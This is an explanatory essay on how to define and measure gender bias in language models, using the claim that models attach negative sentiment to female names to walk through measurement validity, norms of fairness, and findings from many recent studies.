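# Defining bias in language models so that a metric measures it: the case of sentiment and female names

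## What it takes to measure bias in a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on enormous collections of human writing, and the patterns it learns there include social ones, such as which jobs tend to go with "he" and which with "she". Researchers call a model biased when these patterns lead it to treat a group of people unfairly or portray them badly. Measuring bias means putting a number on such a pattern, so that researchers can compare two models or check whether an attempted fix had any effect.

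A bias metric is useful only if it measures the bias people are worried about, and often nobody can tell whether it does. In *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023) reviewed 90 tests of bias in language models. They could not tell which bias was being studied in 11% of the tests, or how a good model should behave in 22%.

It may take only an afternoon to get a number for the claim that language models attach negative sentiment to female names, but working out what that number means is harder.

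### From a prompt to a score

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can yield different continuations. Because each probability depends on the text so far, changing one name near the start can alter everything after it. Chat assistants work this way too, although developers train them further to be helpful and inoffensive. Van der Wal (2026) points out in *Taking a Step Back* that this training can make biased output rarer without necessarily removing the associations behind it.

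A sentiment classifier is a separate program from the language model. It scores how positive or negative a finished text is overall, whoever the text is about. On a common scale, 0 is most negative and 1 is most positive.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, joined the two programs into a test. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue a sentence about a friend who is a baker 1,000 times, then did the same for a friend who is an accountant. Google's sentiment service rated the baker's continuations higher on the whole. Names can go into the slot as easily as occupations, and the definition that Huang and colleagues give covers both. Let $x$ be a prompt containing words that mark one group. Swap each such word for its counterpart in another group, leave everything else alone, and the result is the counterfactual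 input $\tilde{x}$. Write $\mathrm{LM}(x)$ for a continuation drawn from the model and $f_s$ for the classifier. Then

$$S(x) = f_s(\mathrm{LM}(x))$$

is the score of one random continuation, and the test compares the distribution of $S(x)$ with that of $S(\tilde{x})$. The fixed sentence with its slot is a template, and $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ together are a counterfactual pair. The plainest comparison subtracts one average from the other: the sentiment gap is the mean score for female names minus the mean score for male names, so a negative gap disfavours women.

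Here is an invented pair. The names are Claire and Daniel, and an imaginary model has continued each prompt four times.

| Claire came out of the meeting and… | Score | Daniel came out of the meeting and… | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| told us the funding was gone. | 0.20 | told us the deal was off. | 0.31 |
| sat down without a word. | 0.38 | rang his wife with the good news. | 0.72 |
| went back to her desk. | 0.55 | went back to his desk. | 0.57 |
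| made coffee for the men, who thanked her warmly. | 0.91 | said the client had loved his design. | 0.88 |
| Mean | 0.51 | Mean | 0.62 |

The gap is 0.51 − 0.62 = −0.11, which looks like a result against women. Four draws per name are far too few to rule out luck, but even if the gap held up over thousands, the individual scores would be hard to interpret as bias against women. Claire's lowest score comes from bad news about money that doesn't reflect on her. Her highest comes from the line about coffee, the only one in the table that a reader worried about sexism would flag. The two lines about the desk differ only in a pronoun, so the 0.02 difference between their scores comes from the classifier. Kiritchenko and Mohammad, whose 2018 work Huang and colleagues cite, found race and gender biases across more than 200 sentiment systems.

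### Constructs and operational definitions

Nobody can observe bias in a language model directly, and social scientists have long had the same problem with intelligence and social class. They call a property that has to be inferred from observations a construct. The procedure that turns a construct into a number is its operational definition. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) draws a parallel with the IQ test, which is an imperfect measure of intelligence. Gender bias in a model is also a construct, and the sentiment gap over a set of templates is one of many operational definitions of it.

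Confusing the two can hurt people. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) discuss software that US health-care providers used to pick patients for extra care. The extra care was meant for the patients with the greatest needs, and the software measured need by the cost of a patient's care. But Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs because they had unequal access to care. Only 18% of the patients that one such system picked were Black. Even if the system had predicted costs perfectly, it could still have picked the wrong patients.

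A gap of −0.10 is twice a gap of −0.05, but the model that produced it is not necessarily twice as biased. Van der Wal and colleagues add that a measure may distinguish extremely biased models from very biased ones but be useless for comparing less biased models, much as a test on large factorials distinguishes between strong pupils while everyone else scores zero.

### Four levels between a worry and a number

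Later work on AI borrowed a four-level measurement scheme from political science. Adcock and Collier (2001) set it out in *Measurement Validity*, taking many of their examples from research on democracy. The first level is the background concept, which is everything people understand by a word. The researcher selects from that range and writes down one explicit definition, the systematised concept. The third level is the indicators, which are the procedures for scoring cases, and the fourth is the scores themselves. If the scores look strange, the researcher can go back and repair an indicator or rewrite the definition.

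On this account, a measurement is valid when one can meaningfully interpret its scores in terms of the systematised concept. Disputes about concepts are therefore separate from disputes about measurement. Scholars who treat democracy as yes-or-no and scholars who grade it by degrees have chosen different definitions, and better scoring will not settle their argument. A scholar who accepts a definition but finds that the scores put the wrong countries at the top of the list is disputing the measurement.

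The claim about female names goes through the levels like this (the numbers are again invented).

| Level | The claim about female names |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by a model's bias against women: insults, stereotypes, worse advice, gloomier stories, women missing from the text altogether |
| Systematised concept | When prompts differ only in a first name, the model writes more negative text after names that readers take to be female than after names they take to be male |
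| Indicators | 50 templates, 40 names, 100 continuations per prompt, a sentiment classifier, and a rule for averaging and subtracting |
| Scores | A sentiment gap of −0.03 for one model and +0.01 for another |

The second row leaves out most of the original worry in the first. That is acceptable if somebody chose to leave it out and wrote the decision down. Writing down the concept also lets us identify what is wrong with the coffee line. If the concept is "more negative text", the classifier was right to score that line 0.91, and any objection is to the concept. If the concept is "text that demeans women", the concept is fine, but a sentiment classifier is the wrong indicator. The two desk lines show a fault in the indicator under either concept.

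Jacobs and Wallach brought measurement modelling to the study of fairness in computing, without using these four levels. Measurement modelling is the wider social-science practice of stating and testing the assumptions that link a construct to data. One of their cases is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a US defendant is to reoffend. Its critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Jacobs and Wallach argue that this dispute, which appeared to be about formulas, was about what fairness is. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues then drew on both frameworks for their survey of bias tests.

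Two overlapping groups, based largely at Microsoft Research, explicitly applied the four levels to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) work through a similar example, text that demeans social groups, including women. They start from a broad definition and narrow it to particular linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, before considering who should count the patterns and with what instructions. They keep the definition separate from the counting procedure partly so that more people can question the definition. A woman with no training in machine learning can dispute a list of demeaning patterns but would struggle to dispute a classifier.

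Some critics complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument without first defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used sets of test sentences about stereotypes, relied on crowdworkers who had only a high-level definition. Each worker had to decide alone whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

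Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, write every measurement task in the form "measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population". They argue that all four parts, not just the concept, should be defined, turned into a procedure and then applied. In a name test, the population is the easiest part to neglect. They give the example of a search assistant, where prompts written to provoke stereotypes would vastly overstate how often stereotypes appear in ordinary use. A gap computed over template sentences has a similar weakness, because it describes only those sentences, and people may ask a model for quite different things.

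### Reliability, validity and harm

A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when someone repeats it or changes details that should not matter. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model of teaching quality scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although teachers do not change that much in a year.

Construct validity is the extent to which a score supports the claim that it measures the intended construct. There are several kinds of evidence for it, and the terminology is confusing. Adcock and Collier counted 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity". Jacobs and Wallach use seven. Face validity means that the results look plausible. Content validity means that the procedure covers the parts of the concept that matter and nothing else, so a gap computed only from sentences about offices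 would have low content validity. Convergent validity means that the score agrees with other measures of the same or a closely related construct.

A measure has discriminant validity, also called divergent validity, if it does not correlate strongly with things it should not reflect. When two concepts overlap, how much correlation is acceptable is a matter of judgement. Demeaning text often reads as negative, so a measure of demeaning text should correlate somewhat with sentiment, but Wallach and colleagues would distrust one that merely reproduced the sentiment scores.

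Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a related outcome, such as biased decisions when people use the model. Hypothesis validity is similar, and is how well the scores agree with what researchers already have good reason to believe about the construct. Consequential validity concerns how acting on the scores affects people.

Researchers usually distinguish representational harm from allocative harm. Representational harm occurs when a group is demeaned, left out or otherwise portrayed in a harmful way. Van der Wal gives the example of software that translated Hungarian sentences with genderless pronouns as "She is a nurse" and "He is a CEO". *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) also counts worse performance for some groups as representational harm. Allocative harm occurs when resources, services or opportunities are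 distributed unfairly, as when a hiring system passes over qualified women. A sentiment gap bears most directly on representational harm. A gloomy sentence about Claire does not itself deny her a job, and researchers would have to test whether models that write such sentences also mark down her job application.

### The order of the work

Researchers first describe what models do with female names, before calling any of it bias. They then write a specification that sets out the systematised concept in full: who is affected, compared with whom, against what norm and with what harm in view. Next, they choose the names that will represent gender and decide what to score in the text that follows them, since sentiment is only one option. Finally, they compute the measure, check that it is stable and not driven by other factors, and test it against the model's behaviour in use and against harm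 to people.

When the score doesn't match the harm, researchers have to change either the concept or the measure and repeat some of the earlier steps. Wallach and colleagues expect some repetition even when the two match, because the cost of a procedure can be reason enough to go back and narrow the definition.

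## Describe what models do with female names

Researchers have tested many versions of the hypothesis that language models attach negative sentiment to female names. The direction of the results varies with the model, the language, the task and the woman's role in the text. The hypothesis is easy to believe without testing because models learn from human writing, and plenty of that writing is unkind to women.

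### Words next to politicians' names

*Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) was an early large-scale test. The researchers took about 250,000 politicians' names from Wikidata, a public database, and had language models fill a blank next to each name with an adjective or a verb. The models were of an older type, such as BERT, which guesses a missing word from the text around it. The researchers then took the 100 adjectives most strongly tied to each gender and counted how many were negative according to a sentiment lexicon, a list of words with sentiment scores.

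In English, the adjectives for men were more often negative. Men got political words such as "fascist" and "bolshevik", while women got "lovely" and "blonde", but also "hysterical", "fragile" and "divorced". The researchers suspected that women scored better overall because of a few strongly positive words, such as "beloved". A politician whom a model calls "lovely" and "blonde" gets a good sentiment score, even though she could reasonably object to the description. In a later thesis, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, Stańczak (2023) warns that using models like these to analyse political coverage could give female politicians more stereotyped and less substantive treatment.

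Whether men or women got more negative adjectives depended on the language. For multilingual BERT, the researchers' fitted figures imply that about 40% of adjectives for men and 30% for women were negative in English, compared with 30% for men and 35% for women in Hindi. Arabic and Spanish also had more negative adjectives for women. In Russian, women got more positive words and more negative ones. Chinese showed no clear pattern, and the paper lists French both among the languages that were more negative about women and among those that were more negative about men. Larger models were not noticeably more biased than smaller ones.

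These were real people, however, and there were about four men for every woman. A model that produces "criminal" next to a man's name may have learned the association from text about that particular man.

### Invented names

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, avoided this problem by using invented names. Each model classified the sentiment towards a politician in a news sentence as negative, neutral or positive. A consistent model would give the same answer whichever name was in the sentence. The researchers put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences, in six languages and with seven models, which produced nearly 25 million answers. They then replaced every politician with a fictional person of the same gender, birth year and country.

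Female names scored +0.03 and male names −0.01 relative to the average for all the fictional names. That gap is tiny compared with those in the main experiment, where Adolf Hitler's name scored −0.81 and Jacinda Ardern's +0.12. Still, it favours women, and most of the fictional names with the most positive scores were female. The names with the most negative scores were largely non-Western, and "Vladimir" appeared repeatedly.

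Other tests found almost no difference between how models treat men and women. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave six models 1,000 descriptions of pictures, each written once about a man and once about a woman, and asked which of 26 emotions the person felt. GPT-5 mini showed no significant difference on any emotion. Across all six models, only four of the 155 comparisons reached the usual threshold for significance, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), models rated the people in six written profiles. Swapping the names and pronouns changed the average rating from 4.22 to 4.21.

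### Who gets into the story

A model can also treat women differently by leaving them out or overrepresenting them. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to open a story about a character with a given occupation. They covered 106 occupations, ran each prompt 75 times per model, and inferred the main character's gender from the name the model chose. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five.

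But when the researchers ranked the occupations from most male to most female, the order matched people's stereotypes more closely than it matched US employment figures. The models raised the share of women in nearly every occupation, but the share of men was still largest in the jobs that people think of as men's.

GPT-2 XL, a much older model, made 82% of its main characters male. Chen and colleagues suspect that the pattern reversed because of the later training that makes chat assistants helpful and inoffensive. That is plausible, but GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and training data, so the comparison can't show that this training was the cause.

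In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) asked five models for simple children's stories, using prompts that mentioned no occupation. Four of the five used more male words than female ones, and about 72% of the gendered words in GPT-4o's stories were male. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini leaned towards men in this study but towards women in the study by Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues looked only at the main character's name, while Masoudian and colleagues counted every gendered word, which may explain part of the difference. Neither team measured whether the stories portrayed women positively or negatively.

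### Who gets the blame

The most detailed evidence on how models judge women comes from Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*. They took 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether the writer was at fault. They kept only posts that involved one other person, made both people's genders clear and had at least 70% agreement among voters.

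GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions: a man in conflict with a man, a man with a woman, a woman with a man, and a woman with a woman. It was supposed to change only gendered words, such as pronouns and "girlfriend". It mostly did, but in a check of 50 rewrites, only 92% conveyed the narrator's intended gender. Four models then labeled the narrator as at fault or not.

The table compares pairs of versions that differ in one person's gender, with about 45,000 pairs for each model. The last column is the number of changes that favoured women minus the number that favoured men, divided by the total number of pairs.

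| Model | Verdicts that changed | Share of changes favouring women | Net shift towards women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.3% | 64% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.2% | 73% | 2.4% |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 64% | 5.2% |

Some of these changes have nothing to do with gender. When the researchers ran each post five times without changing it, GPT-5 mini gave its most common verdict only 90–93% of the time. But random changes should favour men about as often as women, and these changes did not.

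The models were more lenient towards a woman when her conduct was in question. Making the narrator a woman cut the odds that the model would blame her by between 9% (Qwen) and 52% (Llama). Separately, the models judged conduct more harshly when it affected a woman. Making the other person a woman multiplied the odds that the model would blame the narrator by 2.7 in Qwen and by 9.2 in GPT-5 mini. This second effect was much larger in every model, even though nobody had asked the models to judge the other person.

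A ninefold increase in the odds of blame can produce a net shift of under 5% because most posts are clear-cut. The odds are the probability of blame divided by the probability of no blame, and the multiplier applies within a single post. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, multiplying them by nine gives 9 to 1,000, and the verdict almost never changes. Verdicts change mainly in posts that were already close.

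One narrator refused to move near a partner's university because the degree didn't seem worth the rent and the debt. All four models' responses supported the narrator when he was a man with a boyfriend, but three of the four blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. Llama's response described the refusal as "a reasonable decision based on financial concerns" in the boyfriend version and accused him of putting money before her ambitions in the girlfriend version.

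That swap also turns a gay couple into a straight one, which could itself affect the verdict, so Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were not about romance. The odds of blame still rose when the other person was a woman, but only about twofold to fourfold. Leniency towards female narrators persisted in three models, but in Qwen it became too small to be sure of.

The models also rated the other person in a sample of the posts. They rated women as more sympathetic, more reasonable, more harmed and less responsible for the conflict than men in the same position. They also rated women as more vulnerable, more in need of protection and less in control of the situation. The differences were modest, at most about 0.6 of a point on a ten-point scale, but had the same direction in all four models.

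### The "women are wonderful" effect

The name "women are wonderful" effect comes from social psychology. It refers to the idea that people tend to rate women more favourably than men on social and moral qualities, which grew out of 1994 work by Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic on whether people are prejudiced against women.

As Sharma and colleagues explain, later psychologists pointed out that warmth and likability rarely bring power or authority. People still associate competence and dominance more with men, and they may penalise women who aren't as kind and caring as expected. The "women are wonderful" effect also overlaps with benevolent sexism, which idealises women while treating them as dependent and in need of care. The models' ratings of women as vulnerable and less in control would fit benevolent sexism, although the researchers think it doesn't fully explain the verdicts.

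*Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Levy, Adler and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found similar results. The study asked thirteen models to settle disagreements between married couples. Only first names, such as Emma and Henry, indicated gender. All thirteen models favoured women over men, with gender-neutral names in between. The scores imply that when the couple was a man and a woman, the models sided with the woman 55% to 82% of the time. These results are among the more direct evidence on names, and they go against the hypothesis.

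Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, examined both the verdict and the wording of advice. They wrote 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator admits to bad behaviour and introduces themselves as a man or a woman. In disputes between partners, all ten models were harsher on men. On average, they put the whole blame on the narrator 23 percentage points more often when he was a man. The difference was 7.5 points for Kimi-2.5 and 37.4 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. In disputes outside relationships, the average difference was about 6 points. Gemini-3-Pro, one of the ten models, did the scoring, so any bias of its own could have affected these figures.

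The variation between models is clearest in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026). Bolzoni and Capraro asked ten recent models whether it was acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They asked each question 50 times, and the models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 for abusing a woman and 6.10 for abusing a man, while Claude Fable 5 averaged 4.79 and 5.06. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always answered 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7, whether the victim was a woman or a man.

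In another task, the ten models predicted the gender of the child who had written a phrase about, for example, a doll or an action figure. Two models attributed "boyish" phrases to girls more often than "girlish" phrases to boys. Three did the opposite, and five showed no clear difference. Anyone who had tested only one or two of these models would have drawn a confident but wrong conclusion about language models in general.

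### Where women come off worse

Some recent studies do find that models treat women worse. The evidence from politicians' names in Hindi, Arabic and Spanish fits the original hypothesis most directly. Much of the rest concerns how models assess women's work or write about women, where sentiment may be irrelevant.

In *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) analysed ChatGPT's scores for 89,744 journal articles that British universities had submitted to a national assessment. ChatGPT saw only the title and abstract, yet articles with a male first author scored slightly higher in most fields. The researchers also compared ChatGPT's ranking with one based on human reviewers' scores, which they had only as departmental averages. Compared with the human-based ranking, ChatGPT's favoured men in 23 of 34 fields. The difference was statistically significant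 in 13 fields and favoured men in 11 of those.

A female name cannot have caused this, because ChatGPT was never given one. Men and women often work on different topics with different methods, and ChatGPT may give higher scores to the topics and methods that are more common among men. A test that swaps names would not detect this effect, but women could still be disadvantaged if a university used the scores.

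Kousha and Thelwall also describe experiments that did change the names. In one, reported in *Justice in Judgment* (2025), nine models reviewed 252 machine-learning papers. The experiment paired each name with a prestigious or a less prestigious university, so that gender and status could vary separately. Gemini and Llama tended to rate papers higher under male names, while GPT-4o mini and Mistral tended to favour female names, but the effects were small. According to *Prestige over merit* (2025), biases that seemed weak in the models' final ratings were more visible in the probabilities the models gave to each possible rating.

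Another experiment attributed the same 330 economics papers to different authors. ChatGPT, Gemma and Llama rated the papers higher under the names of top male economists than under those of top female economists. Differences in how famous the economists were may explain some of this gap, as Kousha and Thelwall point out.

Women who use language models may also get worse answers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compares prompts written in a style more common among men with prompts in a style more common among women, which includes hedges such as "maybe" and words such as "we" and "lovely". Prompts in the style more common among women got shorter, simpler and less formal answers. Style influenced the answers more than explicit signs of gender, such as names. Some people would prefer a simpler answer, but a woman who wants help with a professional report could be at a disadvantage.

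The difference can also be small with a neutral prompt and large with a biased one, so testing only the neutral prompt can miss it. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) had a model write essays about people from their biographies and measured how much of the language was agentic, meaning that it presented the person as active and capable. With a neutral prompt, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.610 for men and 0.591 for women. When the prompt introduced gender bias, the score for women fell to 0.288, while the score for men rose slightly to 0.631.

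Warm language can also carry a stereotype. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), models wrote short persuasive texts in a male and a female condition. They used more affectionate, polite and communal language in the female condition, and more direct and agentic language in the male condition. A sentiment classifier might well score the texts for women higher, even though they might not suit a woman who wanted a firm message.

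Some figures that seem to show hostility to women measure the prompts in a bias test, not a model's writing. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) gives toxicity scores for such prompts. In one pair that differed only in "female" and "male", both prompts had a sentiment score of −0.68, but the female one scored 0.324 for toxicity and the male one 0.285. The gender word alone changed the classifier's toxicity score, before any language model had written a reply.

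### Writing a description that fits

Given these results, the claim that "models attach negative sentiment to female names" is too vague to be right or wrong. A usable description includes the model, the task, the woman's role, the direction and size of the difference, and where the difference varies. Here is one for the blame result.

| Part of the description | The blame result |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
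| Task | Deciding whether the narrator of a Reddit conflict was at fault |
| Role | The woman is either the narrator or the person whom the narrator's conduct affects |
| Direction | Less blame for a narrator who is a woman; more blame for a narrator whose conduct affects a woman |
| Size | A net shift towards women of 1.7–5.2% of comparisons, mostly from the second effect |
| Variation | The second effect is stronger in conflicts about communication and relationships, and weaker in family conflicts |

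The named person's role is the easiest part of the description to leave out. That person can be the subject of a text, someone who has been wronged, the author of a paper or the user who typed the prompt, and a finding about one role may not hold for the others. The description should also record how the text indicated gender. Sharma and colleagues changed pronouns and words such as "girlfriend", so their result may not apply to prompts where a first name is the only clue.

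The models' verdicts condemn the narrator more often when the other person is a woman. A sentiment classifier would usually score condemnation as negative, so the sentiment gap would probably be below zero. That gap would usually be read as bias against women, even though the verdicts favor the woman.

When the narrator is the woman, the verdicts are milder and the gap would probably be above zero. Averaging the two roles could give a gap near zero even if the model favours women in both.

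"Positive sentiment towards women" would be wrong too. It would hide that the models treated women as less in control, and that most of the effect fell on someone other than the woman. It would also suggest that the verdict in the woman's favour is the distorted one. Reddit's voters had blamed the narrator in 44% of the posts where Llama began to do so once the other person was a woman, compared with 17% of the posts where Llama's verdict stayed the same. In some of the posts where the verdict changed, Llama may have been too forgiving of the narrator when the other person was a man.

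## Specify the bias: target, comparison, norm and harm

When Sharma and colleagues changed the other person's gender to female in a Reddit conflict, some of Llama's verdicts changed. To call either verdict biased, someone has to decide what the right verdict was, which the experiment doesn't show. Likewise, a sentiment gap of −0.11 between Claire and Daniel can be called a bias only after someone decides how the model should have behaved.

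In a specification, researchers put that decision in writing, along with the other choices that the claim depends on.

### Bias as departure from a norm

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an old, neutral sense to mean deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, moral or legal, and the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the US figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, so both professions are statistically biased. Whether either is morally biased depends on how jobs ought to be distributed and on what produced the imbalance. Danks and London think the engineering figure is more likely to reflect discrimination, given the history of discrimination against women at work, but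 they don't rule out that something unfair keeps men out of speech pathology.

Sometimes a system can meet one standard only by violating another. Danks and London imagine a program that helps to allocate healthcare, whose developers might deliberately train it on data that reflect a fairer population than the real one. This would make the program statistically biased so that it could be morally unbiased. Danks and London conclude that calling a system biased is uninformative without saying which standard it violates.

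According to Kelly's philosophical study *Bias* (2022), criticizing something as biased typically implies that it departs from a genuine norm systematically, not through random mistakes. A driver who cancels bookings only when the passenger is a Black woman departs systematically from the norm against discrimination. Kelly's account has awkward cases, some of which he raises himself. For example, a person who always makes the same mistake in long division departs systematically from a standard without seeming biased. Kelly replies that he aims to capture the theoretically important notion, not every ordinary use of the word.

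The long-division case suggests that a charge of bias usually needs a comparison as well as a norm. Kelly observes that many biases involve a failure to treat like cases alike. A model that writes gloomily about everyone may write badly, but it is biased against women only if it treats them worse than other people in a relevantly similar position. A specification therefore has to include a comparison, and somebody has to decide which cases are relevantly similar.

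Kelly also allows a non-pejorative sense of "bias", as when a coin is biased towards heads. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a separate sense of this kind. Either way, most people who hear that a model is "biased against women" will take it as criticism, even if the researcher meant only that two averages differ. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that someone who calls an algorithm biased in a policy debate makes moral demands on other people, such as to fix it or to compensate its victims, and that such demands need a public justification.

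### The pirates prompt

Even a norm that looks obvious needs to be stated. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give an example from a test of ethnic bias, in which a model fills the blank in "People who came from [blank] are pirates". The test's designers considered a model more biased the more it preferred particular countries, such as Somalia over Austria.

An unbiased model might give every country the same probability, or it might give each country the probability it had without the word "pirates". Both norms require the model to ignore the fact that Austria has no coast. A third norm would require equal probabilities only after accounting for geography and history. A fourth would require the gap in probability between Somalia and Austria to be the same for every word related to the sea, whether or not the word is an insult.

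Suppose a model gives Somalia a probability of 4% and Austria 1% when the sentence ends in "pirates", and the same probabilities when it ends in "seamen" (the figures are invented). The model fails the norm of equal probabilities but passes the fourth norm, because replacing "seamen" with "pirates" doesn't change either country's probability. One could also object that the sentence insults a whole country however the model completes it, and that a good model would avoid completing it.

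"Claire came out of the meeting and…" is a less offensive prompt, but its right continuation is no more obvious.

### Four ideas of a good model

The desired outcome is the part of the specification that describes how a model without the bias would behave. The claim about female names is compatible with at least four desired outcomes.

**Equal sentiment** is the easiest norm to test, because it only requires swapping the names and checking whether the score changes. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assumed a good model would treat groups identically. Wang, Phan and colleagues suspect that this norm is popular partly because it is easy to test.

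But a model that writes equally vicious text about Claire and Daniel has no sentiment gap. The same negative text may also do more harm to one group than to another. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that people tend to remember information that confirms what they already believe, so negative content does more harm to groups that people already stereotype. A story in which Claire bursts into tears at work may confirm a reader's view of women, while the same reader would take the story to be only about Daniel if he were the one crying.

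**Fidelity to facts** would allow a gap that reflects a real difference. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues contrast a practitioner who wants a model's links between gender and occupation to match employment figures, without exaggeration, with one who wants no link at all. Both want to reduce stereotyping, but they would score the same model differently. This norm helps little with invented people, because there is no fact about what Claire did after the meeting. It is more useful when the prompt supplies facts, such as a manager's notes on an employee, or when the name belongs to a real politician whose record may explain an unflattering word.

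**No harmful output for anyone** sets a minimum standard and needs no comparison between groups. A model that is equally vicious to every group fails it, but a model that never insulted women and consistently gave them duller stories would pass. An average over ordinary prompts can hide one appalling answer in ten thousand, so this standard needs a different test. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest using prompts written to provoke bad behaviour and examining the full range of possible outputs.

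**Justified difference** requires the model to treat groups differently when there is good reason to. If a user asks whether Claire and Daniel could be drafted into the US military, the answers should differ, because the draft applies only to men. Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such cases "difference awareness" and built eight benchmarks to test it. Each benchmark has 1,000 "difference questions", whose correct answers distinguish between two groups, and 1,000 "equality questions", whose correct answers treat the groups alike.

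Among the difference questions, let $A$ be the number for which the model picks the correct group, $B$ the number for which it picks the wrong group, and $C$ the number for which it answers that there is no difference. Among the equality questions, let $D$ and $E$ be the numbers for which it wrongly picks one group or the other. The two scores are

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}.$$

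DiffAware is low when a model misses real differences between groups. CtxtAware, short for contextual awareness, is low when a model differentiates between groups when it shouldn't. A model that gets 700 of 1,000 difference questions right and wrongly picks a group in 100 equality questions scores 0.70 on DiffAware and 0.875 on CtxtAware. A model that always answers "no difference" scores zero on DiffAware, although it would do very well on most older benchmarks.

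Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, the two that did best on popular fairness benchmarks, scored at least 0.95 on those benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures, where guessing scores about 0.33. Telling models to be unbiased lowered their DiffAware scores in nearly every case. After being told to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

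Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They split the task in two, so that a model first decided whether different treatment was warranted and then answered the question. Across ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, and the four benchmarks that depend on values, the split produced the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations. Some of the earlier failures therefore probably came from how researchers posed the question. However, correcting the model's answer at the first step sometimes left the final decision no better, or made it worse.

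On these four benchmarks, the "correct" answers are moral judgements. One includes questions about whether there should be an effort to recruit more Black Americans into an occupation, and it counts "yes" as correct where they are underrepresented. Opponents of affirmative action would mark the answers differently. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the benchmarks whose values they share. They also don't report results separately for gender, so we can't tell from their scores how well models recognise justified differences between women and men.

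A justification for treating two groups differently has to fit the case, or it could excuse almost any difference. The models judge conduct more harshly when it affects women. The argument that the same threat is often more dangerous to a woman may justify this for threats, but it doesn't explain why refusing to move near a partner's university would be worse when the partner is a girlfriend.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish tests by whether they concern facts, values or associations. The typical name test concerns associations, because the prompt doesn't specify whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. More than half the benchmarks they reviewed were of this kind. They consider such tests useful for finding what to investigate further. That is a reasonable way to treat a sentiment gap when no desired outcome has been specified.

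### The other choices

A female name can belong to the person in the text or to the user who typed the prompt, but the harm may fall on a reader instead, such as a girl who learns from stories what women do. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) found that researchers used "racial bias" both for bias expressed in a text and for bias against the text's author. Researchers should also consider people who never use the model. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) calls for papers to identify indirect as well as direct stakeholders, and notes that a person can become a stakeholder unknowingly. For example, an employee may not know that her manager drafted her appraisal with a chatbot.

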